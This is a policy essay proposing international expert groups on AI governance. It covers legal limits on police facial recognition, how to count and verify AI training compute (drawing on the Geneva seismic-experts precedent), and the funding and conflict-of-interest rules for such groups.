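The AI Act does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a camera network that police share with an intelligence service stays under the Act when police use it for ordinary crime. The national security exemption in the Council of Europe's AI treaty is looser because it has no such limit.

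A government can apply such a label very broadly. In Glukhin's case, Moscow police requested recordings from 22 cameras for an inquiry into "extremism" at mass public events, although he had protested alone, holding a piece of cardboard. The European Convention on Human Rights is stricter than the AI treaty on this point. It lists national security as a possible reason for interfering with private life, but the state must still show that the interference was lawful and necessary.

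The new group could draft a procedure for using these exemptions, which states negotiated hard to get, but it could not remove them. An official would have to sign a written decision stating why an operation concerns national security and when the exemption expires, and an independent reviewer with security clearance would check the decision. The government would publish only the number of decisions each year. This would not reveal any operation, but a sudden rise would give parliament a reason to ask questions.

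If the group worked through the UN panel, whose mandate is non-military, it would be unclear whether the group could cover bodies such as the French gendarmerie, which polices the countryside but belongs to the armed forces. The group should define its scope by the task, so that a soldier who scans faces at a village market counts as police.

Some states will refuse to cooperate at all. Russia stopped communicating with the European Court of Human Rights about Glukhin's case in March 2022 and left the European Convention that September. Moscow had more than 3,000 cameras with live facial recognition in 2017 and more than 220,000 by 2022. An expert report would have been no more likely than the court's judgment to stop this growth.

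The group could still establish facts without a government's help. The judges drew on a report by OVD-Info, an independent Russian human rights project, which had counted 219 detentions after protests in 2018 and found that police files hardly ever mentioned facial recognition. People take serious risks to provide this kind of evidence, so a group that could not protect them would learn very little about the countries with the worst practices.

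### Should courts and parliaments handle this alone?

Many lawyers would object that rights are not a technical subject. Judges hear both sides and can order a remedy, and voters can remove politicians who allow too much surveillance. Unelected experts can do neither, and their well-written safeguards may make a practice look acceptable that a parliament would otherwise have banned. Litigation has also changed police practice without them. After Thompson and Carlo sued, London police dropped broad watchlist categories such as "victims" and "associates" and paid Thompson a settlement, according to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*.

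The objection is right about who should decide but weaker on who should prepare the decision, because judges themselves say that much of this work is not theirs. Holgate and Farbey stressed that they were not assessing the merits of facial recognition, and they refused to consider the possible effects of permanent cameras, such as those in the London district of Croydon, because that would be speculation. In Bridges' case, the Court of Appeal said it was not the court's job to design police policies. Judges can also answer only the questions that claimants bring, and in England the second such case came more than five years after the first.

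Parliaments could fill the gap, but Britain's has largely left the subject to police policy. Big Brother Watch says the government has now promised to put a legal framework before Parliament, while also planning a fivefold increase in the technology. Members of Parliament will have to choose watchlist categories, error limits and rules on permanent cameras. A standing group could show them what each option would mean in practice, including how much of a city a hotspot rule would cover, a question the High Court had no reason to consider.

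Experts could still make surveillance respectable. Whenever the group drafts rules for a practice, it should therefore include a ban among the options and explain what police would lose and the public would gain from a ban.

### Members, sources and dissent

Twenty independent experts would be enough. Six would be lawyers from several legal traditions who know human rights, police powers and criminal evidence. Five would be engineers and statisticians, at least two of whom have run field trials. Four would come from data protection authorities or police oversight bodies. They would serve in a personal capacity and withdraw from cases involving their own authority. The other five would represent affected communities, such as migrants, protest organisers and people whom police have wrongly stopped.

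Community organisations would choose these last five through an open call, without a government veto, and the five would have the same vote as everyone else. Serving police and intelligence officers would not join, because the group would often examine their employers. They would still give evidence, since engineers and campaigners may not know what officers can realistically check in the seconds after an alert.

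The London case shows why the group should separate testimony from argument. Carlo had watched many camera deployments and saw police stop Thompson. The judges accepted that she knew a lot about how the system worked in practice, but excluded most of her evidence because she was giving opinions as an advocate and was not bound by the duties of an expert witness. The group would record what witnesses saw in one document and what they thought should happen in another, so that a court or treaty committee could use the first without endorsing the second.

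People who face reprisals would speak to two members and receive a pseudonym. The group would keep their names outside the country concerned and never give them to any government, even one that funds the group. The state would receive the substance of the allegation and have 60 days to reply. If it did not reply, the group could draw its own conclusions, as the judges did in Glukhin's case. No finding could rest on one anonymous source.

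Any member could publish a signed dissent alongside a report, but would have to state whether they dispute a fact, such as an error rate, or a value judgement, such as whether catching burglars justifies scanning a shopping street. More data may resolve a factual dispute, but the group should pass a disagreement about values to the drafting body intact.

### Model clauses and impact assessments

The group's main product would be model clauses that a treaty committee, a parliament or a police authority could adopt. The court cases and trials already suggest several:

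| Problem | Draft duty | Choice left to governments |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow police did not have to record their use of facial recognition | Log every search and alert, and tell people whom police stop because of one | When police may delay telling them |
| South Wales Police had a catch-all watchlist category | List every permitted category in advance | Which offences are serious enough |
| London's hotspot rules may cover most of the city | Publish a map of all permitted locations | The largest share of a city that cameras may cover |
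| Essex Police cited a threshold from tests of other software | Test the actual software, threshold and watchlist size on the street | The highest acceptable false alert rate for any group |
| A Kentucky detective allegedly relied on a match alone | Write down independent evidence before an arrest | Exceptions for immediate danger |

The second product would be a method for assessing impact before police switch the cameras on. The Council of Europe's general method for AI systems could be the framework, and the group would add the calculations needed for surveillance. A police force would first have to consider less intrusive alternatives, such as extra patrols and better street lighting, which the European Data Protection Board mentions. The force would then estimate the errors at each threshold, for the public as a whole and for each demographic group.

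Suppose a force expects to scan 100,000 people in a weekend against a list of 18,000, and 20 people on the list will walk past. By the laboratory's figures, lowering the threshold from 55 to 50 would find about one more wanted person every two weekends. It would also cause about 35 more false alerts each weekend, or roughly 70 for every additional wanted person found. The force would have to publish this estimate, break it down by race and sex, and say how many false alerts it expects to end in a stop.

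After three months the police force would repeat the calculation with its own results. If the cameras recognised only half of the wanted people, as in the Cambridge trial, the force would have to apply for permission again using the lower figure.

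## A compute group: what measurement and verification trials show

Compute looks like the easiest of the three subjects to regulate, but a legal duty usually depends on how much training the chips did, which engineers can count in several ways. The number of chips in a data centre is the same whoever counts it, whereas the error rate of a police camera changes with the street and the watchlist. A large collection of chips is also hard to hide because it takes up space, draws electricity and gives off heat.

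### Why compute is countable

Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that a single company has at least 80 per cent of the world market at several steps of the supply chain. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the leading chips and Nvidia in the United States designs them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with nuclear technology, where each item covered by the main export-control group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Inspectors could therefore start at a few factories and track the chips from there.

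Ownership of the largest AI supercomputers is concentrated too. By the UN panel's figures, the United States has 75 per cent of their computing power, China has 15 per cent and everyone else has 10 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a similar American share for May 2025 and expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about 670 billion dollars on computing clusters in 2026. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover about 90 per cent of the computing power the panel counted. But the panel counted only known clusters, and a treaty would also have to deal with unknown ones.

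Belfield acknowledges that the case for regulating compute would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the compute needed for training or if developers learned to spread one training run over many sites. A third problem is that developers increasingly use compute after training. A model that works through a problem at length before it answers can outperform a larger model that answers at once, so training compute is a less reliable indicator of a model's abilities than it used to be.

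### Does the model cross the line?

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and what it learns is stored in adjustable numbers called parameters. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards. This gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 60 per cent of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

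Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. Suppose this stage takes another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it counts, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the model exceeds the threshold.

Even a rule to "count reinforcement learning" is ambiguous, because a developer could argue that producing attempts is ordinary use of the model rather than training. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it once takes about six. On these assumptions, a quarter of the compute goes to producing attempts.

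| What the rule counts | Total for this model (FLOP) | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| The first stage of training only | 6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Also the learning part of reinforcement learning | 9.75 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Also the attempts the model produces | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Only operations on 32-bit numbers | Close to zero, if training used 16-bit numbers | No |

The last row shows a drafting problem. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most training with shorter numbers because it is faster. Read literally, the definition would exempt most of the models Miotti wants to restrict.

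Scholefield and colleagues found that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should cover only the first stage of training or also later improvements and use. The EU uses a broad count, which under the AI Act's preamble includes work meant to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The example model would therefore probably exceed the EU's threshold. A treaty that copied the 10²⁵ threshold without the EU's counting rule could exempt the same model.

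A standing group would have to settle several other definitions. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, the smaller number goes into the formula, and an inspector who used the larger one would overestimate the compute tenfold. The group would also have to decide who is responsible when one company trains a model and another improves it, and whether failed runs count.

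#### Estimating from the outside

An inspector who cannot see the developer's records has to estimate training compute from the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed for 30 days would do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of full speed, the run would use 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At 30 per cent, it would use 7.8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Two competent inspectors could therefore count the same chips but disagree about whether the law applies, because they assumed different speeds.

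The same arithmetic gives the number of places that would need monitoring under a treaty. This table assumes H100-type chips running at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti's line for mandatory safeguards | One chip, in about a month |
| 10²⁴ | Miotti's line for a ban | About 320 |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's AI Act | About 3,200 |
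| 10²⁶ | A US executive order of 2023, since revoked | About 32,000 |

Belfield expects the largest training runs of 2030 to need tens of millions of such chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Nobody could hide a run that large, but 3,200 chips would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre, and a developer could split them among ten sites of 320 each. A lower threshold would cover a larger number of dangerous models only if inspectors could find many more sites, including much smaller ones. Drafters should therefore ask how hard a threshold would be to verify before they put it in a text.

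#### Should the number rise or fall?

Everyone who has proposed a threshold expects to revise it, but they disagree on the direction. Belfield describes thresholds that rise over time so that they cover only the few largest models. Miotti wants his to fall as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 6 × 10²³ within four years to keep covering that capability. By then it might also cover hundreds of harmless models.

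These are different policies, and governments, not experts, would have to choose whether to supervise the leading developers or every model above a certain level of danger. A standing group could then calculate the revisions. The EU gave that job to the Commission, the 2023 US order gave it to the commerce secretary, and a Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, would have given it to a state agency. No international body has an equivalent role.

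### Twenty years of seismology in Geneva

The closest precedent for a compute group is the Group of Scientific Experts, a committee of seismologists that met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996 to work out how countries could detect secret underground nuclear tests. For most of that time, the United States and the Soviet Union were still openly conducting underground tests.

Earlier attempts had gone badly. In September 1957 the United States set off the first underground nuclear explosion to contain its radioactivity. Its Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected the shock from no farther than 400 kilometres away. Seismologists protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). The following year, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and discussed a network of 160 to 170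 listening posts, which was never built. Even with the network, inspectors would have had to visit the sites of doubtful events, of which the Soviet Union expected about 20 a year and the United States about 100.

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal because scientists could not yet verify a ban on them, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. Experts continued to meet occasionally at the Geneva disarmament conference. After one meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate and a steady agenda. Sweden proposed one, and the conference created it on 22 July 1976.

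#### Who took part

States sent the members, who were mostly seismologists. The Soviet Union missed the first session but soon joined, and a Chinese expert was taking part by 1986. The group also invited countries that did not belong to the conference, including Australia and Norway. This mattered because a Norwegian, Frode Ringdal, served as scientific secretary for all 20 years. In that time the group had only two chairs, both Swedish.

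The group held its thirty-second session in August 1991 (Conference on Disarmament, 1991), so it had met about twice a year. Console, a member, also describes workshops and parties. One American expert invited the whole group to a reception at his hotel at every session. The effect of this contact is hard to measure, but people who had known each other for ten years could probably discuss a suspicious recording more frankly than delegates who had just met.

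The group had a narrow mandate to describe a network of stations, a way to send their data and the centres that would analyse it. It did not have to decide whether a test ban was desirable. The group found a sensible way to limit how much data countries had to hand over. Each station would routinely report a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and send the full recording only when someone asked about a particular event.

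#### Three tests

The group then tried out its design on a global scale.

| Test | What countries exchanged | Who analysed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Short measurements, mostly over the weather services' network | Experimental centres in up to four countries |
| 1991 | Measurements and full recordings, over faster links | Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and near Washington |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | Data from more than 200 stations and other facilities | One prototype centre near Washington |

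Most of the signals came from natural earthquakes, which were convenient because they were plentiful and did not require any government to disclose its own activities. By the end of the third test, in which more than 50 countries took part, the prototype centre had catalogued 99,212 events.

Governments negotiated the treaty from 1994 to 1996, so only the first two tests were finished before the talks began. The third ran during the talks and for more than three years afterwards. The negotiators' instructions, published by the Acronym Institute, required them to take the group's work into account. Ringdal and colleagues report that the negotiators drew heavily on it for the seismic part of the monitoring system. In January 1996, while diplomats were still negotiating the text, the Norwegian institute NORSAR presented lessons from the third test, published as *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996).

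The prototype centre's software and many of the experts later moved to the treaty organisation in Vienna. The software transfer took until 2002. The Vienna network has since detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

#### What took so long

Part of the delay was technical, because in the 1970s stations sent their results by telex at about 80 bits a second, far too slow for full recordings. Most of it was political. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) notes that governments had little or no interest in a test ban when they set up the group, and the experts kept working until that changed. The paper describes the group as the only multilateral disarmament dialogue that continued through the Cold War.

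Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, concluded that technical work can start before anyone has promised to negotiate. He also thought the formal link to the disarmament conference was important because it allowed governments to pay for stations and tests as well as send people to meetings. Brazil and Norway have since proposed a similar group on dismantling nuclear weapons and discussed the proposal with other states at a meeting described in VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*.

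Good verification was not enough to bring the nuclear test ban treaty into force. The Geneva talks ended in August 1996 without consensus, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. It was still not in force in 2026 (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*). Forty-four named countries must ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia. Any treaty on compute would need at least two of those nine governments.

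The treaty also leaves each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test, with the Vienna organisation supplying data. A compute group would probably have to accept the same limit, since neither the United States nor China is likely to let a committee declare it in breach.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because a training run produces no signal like the shock waves from an explosion. Those waves cross borders, so Norway could detect Soviet tests from its own territory. Satellites can detect a large building and its heat, but inspectors need the owners' help to find out what the chips inside are doing.

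### What verification of AI compute has tried so far

Researchers published several long catalogues of verification methods in 2025 and 2026. Governments have tested very few of these methods with each other, and none of the published trials seems to have involved American and Chinese inspectors checking each other's AI data centres.

| Method | What exists | What is still on paper |
|---|---|---|
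| Chip registry | Company sales records and serial numbers; a planned American pilot in Panama | A shared international register of every advanced chip |
| Location check | Optional software from Nvidia for its customers | A check that rival governments both trust |
| Data-centre inspection | Long practice in nuclear and chemical treaties | Foreign inspectors in an AI data centre |
| Checks built into hardware | Security features on some chips | Proof of what a chip computed that survives tampering by a state |

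**Registries.** Belfield proposes giving every state-of-the-art chip a unique identity, recording each change of owner and auditing a random sample. The nearest thing to a trial is an American project to document where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from, starting with Panama's ports and customs authorities. The State Department offered funding for it in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, other members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, could join if the pilot succeeds. The project could show whether customs officers in several countries can keep one reliable list. Because it is meant to speed up trusted shipments, it would not show whether a registry can catch a government that wants to cheat.

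To check a chip's location, a trusted server can send it a coded question and time the answer. Signals travel at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer does not show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. The method also depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's software helps customers keep track of their own chips, which is much easier than checking an owner who wants to deceive.

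**Inspection.** *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, meaning that no technical obstacle remains, whether or not anyone has done it. The study cautions that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding form of audit, which includes visits at short notice and taking sample chips apart, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

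Inspectors could borrow much from arms control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points to the hundreds of site visits that the United States and the Soviet Union's successors made under a 1991 nuclear arms treaty, and to the 97 chemical weapons factories that states declared under another treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests comparing a data centre with its building plans to find hidden rooms, and installing cameras that show if someone has interfered with them. It also suggests looking for implausible explanations, such as an AI company's claim that it spent a billion dollars of compute on weather simulations.

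Verification depends heavily on where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres apart from other computing, since an inspector who measures a building's electricity use cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing there. It also recommends keeping them away from sensitive military sites, where no government will welcome foreign inspectors. It estimates that both measures could take effect within one to two years. They would be far cheaper for data centres that companies have not yet built, which is a reason to agree on them early.

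**Hardware.** Belfield describes another proposal, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the owner keeps its commercial secrets. But the auditor can challenge only registered chips, however good the cryptography, so the registry should come first.

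### Export controls and the experts behind them

Governments already have one standing expert group that revises technical limits on computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, coordinates its 42 members' export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. Its Expert Group, made up of specialists from the members, meets in Vienna to review proposed changes to the control lists. The yearly plenary adopts changes by consensus, and each member then applies the lists through its own law and decides its own licences. The lists have long included a performance limit for computers, which members have raised several times as ordinary machines became faster.

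This experience is useful to anyone revising a compute threshold. But the arrangement controls the sale of goods, not what buyers do with them, and its membership is awkward for AI because it includes Russia as well as the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Taiwan. Consensus became much harder to reach after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States and several partners adopted matching national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment without waiting for the other members. The experts' work remained usable because countries could copy a technical definition that the plenary had not adopted.

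Pax Silica avoids the Russian veto by including only countries that want to work with the United States. That makes it a good place to test a registry, but it is a poor place to negotiate limits because China is not a member.

China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in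 advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

These rules could hinder joint verification. A Chinese engineer who showed foreign inspectors how a computing cluster divides up its work might be exporting a controlled technology, and American engineers could have the same problem under American law. Before any joint trial, both governments would need to issue a licence for it that lists what each team may see.

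### A group of rivals

The compute group should have 22 members and, unlike the other two groups, consist mainly of government experts. Independent scientists can write a good definition, but they cannot give the group access to a data centre or lend it a thousand chips. The seismic group could run its tests because the states that sent its members also provided the stations.

| Expertise | Members | Main task |
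|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacturing | 4 | Say what a chip can do and how to identify it |
| Data-centre engineering | 4 | Relate chips, electricity and cooling to actual use |
| Large-scale training | 3 | Write the counting rules |
| Inspection under arms treaties | 4 | Plan visits that hosts will accept |
| Cryptography and hardware security | 3 | Try to defeat each proposed check |
| Customs and export licensing | 2 | Follow chips across borders |
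| Planning compute for poorer countries | 2 | Work out what access would require |

The United States and China should have four members each, and no other country should have more than two. American and Chinese experts should work in mixed teams so that each side sees the other's method as well as its results. China would object to a government delegate from Taiwan, but the group could invite Taiwanese chip engineers as individual specialists, somewhat as the seismic group invited countries from outside the disarmament conference. If China refuses even that, the group should consult the engineers in writing.

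A mandate from the UN General Assembly would give all states a stake in the group, and no single government could veto it. VERTIC's workshops favoured the same route for nuclear disarmament. The American government might stay away because it opposes the UN panel. The fallback would be a trial between American and Chinese institutes in a third country, with results going to both governments and later to the UN. The group should not work under the UN panel, whose non-military mandate is too narrow for this subject.

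Some of the group's work should be on access to compute, to give developing countries a reason to take part. The engineers who estimate how many chips a secret training run would need can also estimate how many chips and how much electricity a group of African states would need for a shared facility. They could examine offers of cheap computing from abroad as well. The UN panel mentions that withdrawing such support can be used to coerce, so a buyer would want to know whether the supplier could switch the machines off.

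#### Protecting commercial data

The seismologists' two levels of data would work well here. Every declared site would routinely report how many advanced chips it has, how much electricity they used and whether any training run passed an agreed size. Inspectors would be entitled to more data, such as the logs of one run over one week, only if there were a specific doubt.

Inspectors would read those logs on the owner's machines at the site and take no copies. They would never need to see a model's parameters or training data. Their report would give the estimated compute and the margin of error, and list anything the owner had refused to show. Company engineers would explain the equipment but would not be members of the group, because they could learn a competitor's methods there.

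#### Joint trials before any treaty

The seismic group took eight years to reach its first global test. A compute group could start testing within a year because it can begin with one building. It should practise on runs that nobody minds revealing, as the seismologists practised on earthquakes.

In the first trial, a host would train a harmless model on about 1,000 chips and seal a record of the compute used. An American team, a Chinese team and a third team would each estimate that amount, first from the number of chips and the electricity bill, then with the logs as well. The group would publish all the estimates next to the true figure. The results would show how much more accurate inspectors' estimates are when they can see the logs, and companies will want to know that before they agree to share them.

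The second trial would test the registry. The host would list 1,000 chips, secretly remove 20 and ask the teams to find out whether any were missing. A team that checked 150 of the listed chips at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The host could also try to fool the location check with a copied key. The group's cryptographers should try to cheat in this trial, because the checks need to work on dishonest hosts.

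In the third trial, inspectors from the two rivals would visit a working commercial data centre, first in a neutral country and then on each other's territory. They would arrive at short notice, and the owner could cover equipment unrelated to the question. If either government refused this step, the group should still publish the methods it had tested in the first two trials.

#### A threshold in an annex

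The treaty's main text would contain the duty, for example to report and test any model above the threshold. The number and the counting rules would go in a technical annex. A first version might contain these rules:

- The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Developers count every operation that helps to train the model, at any numerical precision, including the attempts it produces during reinforcement learning.
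- They add up the work done at all sites and by all companies that contributed to the model.
- They count only the parameters that the model actually uses for each token.
- A separate entry covers the compute used to run a finished model, and has no number yet.

States that want to limit the running of models later could then fill in the last entry without amending the treaty itself.

The trials would also show how far inspectors' estimates can fall short. If the estimates were as much as 30 per cent too low, a run measured at 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have reached 10²⁵. The annex should then require a closer look at any run measured above 7 × 10²⁴. As inspectors improved, the group could raise that figure, so that fewer developers faced a closer look.

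The group would review the annex every six months. It could correct the counting rules itself unless a government objected within 60 days, because a new chip or training method might otherwise quickly open a loophole. Only governments could change the threshold. The Montreal Protocol lets a majority bind everyone to such a change, which the United States and China would be unlikely to accept. A state should instead be able to opt out of a new threshold if it gives its reasons in public and stays bound by the old one. This would be weaker than a binding vote, but no single government could block an update for everyone else, as one can under the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule.

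## Money, staff and conflicts of interest

A compute group that reviews its annex every six months needs money every year, even when no government is negotiating. Money also affects who can join. Experts the group doesn't pay need another salary, and in AI that salary often comes from a company whose products the group would examine.

### What comparable bodies cost

Governments finance the IPCC through voluntary contributions, which no longer cover its spending. In 2025 they gave 3.8 million Swiss francs and it spent 6.9 million, so its cash fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million francs, according to the IPCC (2026). The loss of American funding explains part of the shortfall, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Most of the money helps representatives of poorer countries attend meetings. The researchers who write the reports volunteer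 hundreds of hours, so very little of the budget pays for their time.

The secretariat has calculated what would happen if contributions stayed at the 2025 level:

| Spending plan | Total for 2026–2029 (million francs) | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 32.9 | None by the end of 2028 |
| Partly online from 2027, with less translation | 26.2 | 3.7 million at the end of 2029 |
| Fully online from 2027, with no editing or translation | 17.4 | 12.5 million at the end of 2029 |

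After a meeting in Bangkok in March 2026, IPCC chair Jim Skea told Inside Climate News that he expected to have enough money for the current reports, except in some of the worst cases. By the Bonn climate meetings, the IPCC had received only 19 per cent of its approved budget for the year, PINA reported. Disagreement also adds to the cost of meetings. IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures, IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline* notes that contentious sessions may need extra nights or days. A compute group with American and Chinese delegates should probably budget for extra meeting time.

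The EU's scientific panel on AI is publicly funded, but its members are paid for only part of their work. Under the European Commission's regulation, experts earn a fee only as the rapporteur or a contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. Each task has one rapporteur and two contributors, so the other 57 members read and vote on the result unpaid. Members also get no fee for preparing a qualified alert on their own initiative, so these warnings depend on volunteers.

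Neither the regulation nor the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) gives a day rate or a number of paid days. The Commission has set a rate of 385 euros per meeting day for its other scientific committees. It reimburses the AI panel's travel only as far as that year's budget allows.

The UN panel has the least secure funding. In its resolution, the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, including for travel from developing countries. The resolution doesn't mention fees for members. The known donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which is part of the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. The amounts they gave are not public.

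### What happened to the Global Partnership on AI

Canada, France and 13 other founding members launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020. It had standing expert groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported the groups with money from their host governments. The experts published reports and ran projects, but no drafting body had asked for this work or had to respond to it.

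In July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's work on AI. The partnership kept its name and ministers' council. *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (Teo and Bae, 2026) reports that ministers at the council's February 2026 meeting in New Delhi described their mission as grounded in the OECD's AI principles.

The Global Partnership on AI relied on host governments, so a change of priorities in Ottawa or Paris could affect the experts who served every member. It also had no drafting body to serve, which made it hard to explain to a finance ministry what would be lost if its expert groups stopped. Because it had both weaknesses at once, we can't tell from its history which mattered more. Members may also have wanted to avoid paying for two sets of expert groups, since the OECD had its own.

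The OECD had an advantage over the partnership because it has a permanent secretariat and its member states adopt formal recommendations on AI. When the member states revised their definition of an AI system in 2023, the Council of Europe's negotiators used it in their treaty almost word for word. New standing groups would benefit from having a first request from a drafting body before they hire anyone.

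### An illustrative budget

Three groups of 20 experts could cost about 3 million euros a year, by the author's calculation. The only published figure used is the Commission's day rate of 385 euros. The costs per trip and per staff post are assumptions, because the published budgets of the IPCC and the two AI panels described here do not give them in a comparable form.

| Item | Calculation | Euros a year |
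|---|---|---|
| Travel | 60 members × 3 trips × 4,000 | 720,000 |
| Expert time | 60 members × 30 days × 385 | 693,000 |
| Secretariat | 9 posts × 180,000 | 1,620,000 |
| **Total (author's calculation)** | | **3,033,000** |

Adding six members, to make groups of 24, 20 and 22, would cost about 141,000 euros more. The host organisation would also charge for administration. The World Meteorological Organization, which houses the IPCC's secretariat, receives 300,000 francs a year for this. Even with these additions, the three groups would cost about half of what the IPCC spent in 2025.

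Staff account for more than half of the total, so moving one of the three yearly meetings online would save only 8 per cent. Expert time is the budget line most likely to be wrong. At 385 euros a day, a member would earn 11,550 euros for six weeks of work, which may suit a salaried professor but not a freelance security researcher. A rate of 1,000 euros a day would raise the total to 4.1 million euros.

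Paying for fewer trips would be a poor way for governments to save money, because the groups have to show their independence and the unfunded members would need an employer, a government or a donor to buy their tickets. At an IPCC bureau meeting in February 2026, the trust fund paid for the travel of 18 of the 62 participants, according to the IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026). If the AI groups paid for only a third of their members, they would save 480,000 euros.

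The budget also leaves out testing. Suppose the compute group trained a model on 1,000 rented chips for 30 days to try out its inspection methods. At an assumed price of two euros per chip per hour, the run would cost 1.44 million euros, nearly half the yearly total. Governments would have to lend chips and testing staff.

### Who can read a declaration of interests

Most scientific bodies ask experts to declare their jobs, grants and investments. These bodies differ in who can see the declarations (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*).

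| Body | How disclosure works |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can search a database of members' individual forms |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Members' interests come out before a meeting or report |
| IPCC | Members disclose in confidence, and a standing committee reviews the forms |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Anyone can download members' declarations |
| UN panel on AI | Members must disclose, but the panel had published no individual declarations by July 2026 |

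A public database lets journalists and rival scientists notice interests that an expert has left out. The WHO's timing helps because a chair who knows about a conflict beforehand can exclude the expert from one discussion and keep them for the rest. Confidential review may encourage members to reveal more, but outsiders have to trust the committee.

The EU's fairly thorough form covers the previous five years and asks about jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and votes on other scientific advisory bodies. Experts must also declare research money that their institution received, even if none of it went to them. This matters in AI because companies finance many university laboratories. Yoshua Bengio belongs to both the EU and UN AI panels. His EU declaration is public, but the UN panel, which he co-chairs, had not published one.

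A surveillance group would need an exception for members who could be in danger if it published the names of their funders, such as someone who organises protests in an authoritarian state. An independent committee could read these members' disclosure forms in confidence and publish only its conclusions.

### The dispute over the UN panel

The General Assembly requires candidates for the UN panel to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they apply, and to keep doing so once appointed. Its resolution calls for voluntary contributions to the panel to be made public but does not call for members' declarations to be published, so outsiders do not know who has given money to the members.

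Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The EU panel's rules would exclude them. Governments at the UN chose a less strict rule, even though they widely agreed on protecting the panel from industry.

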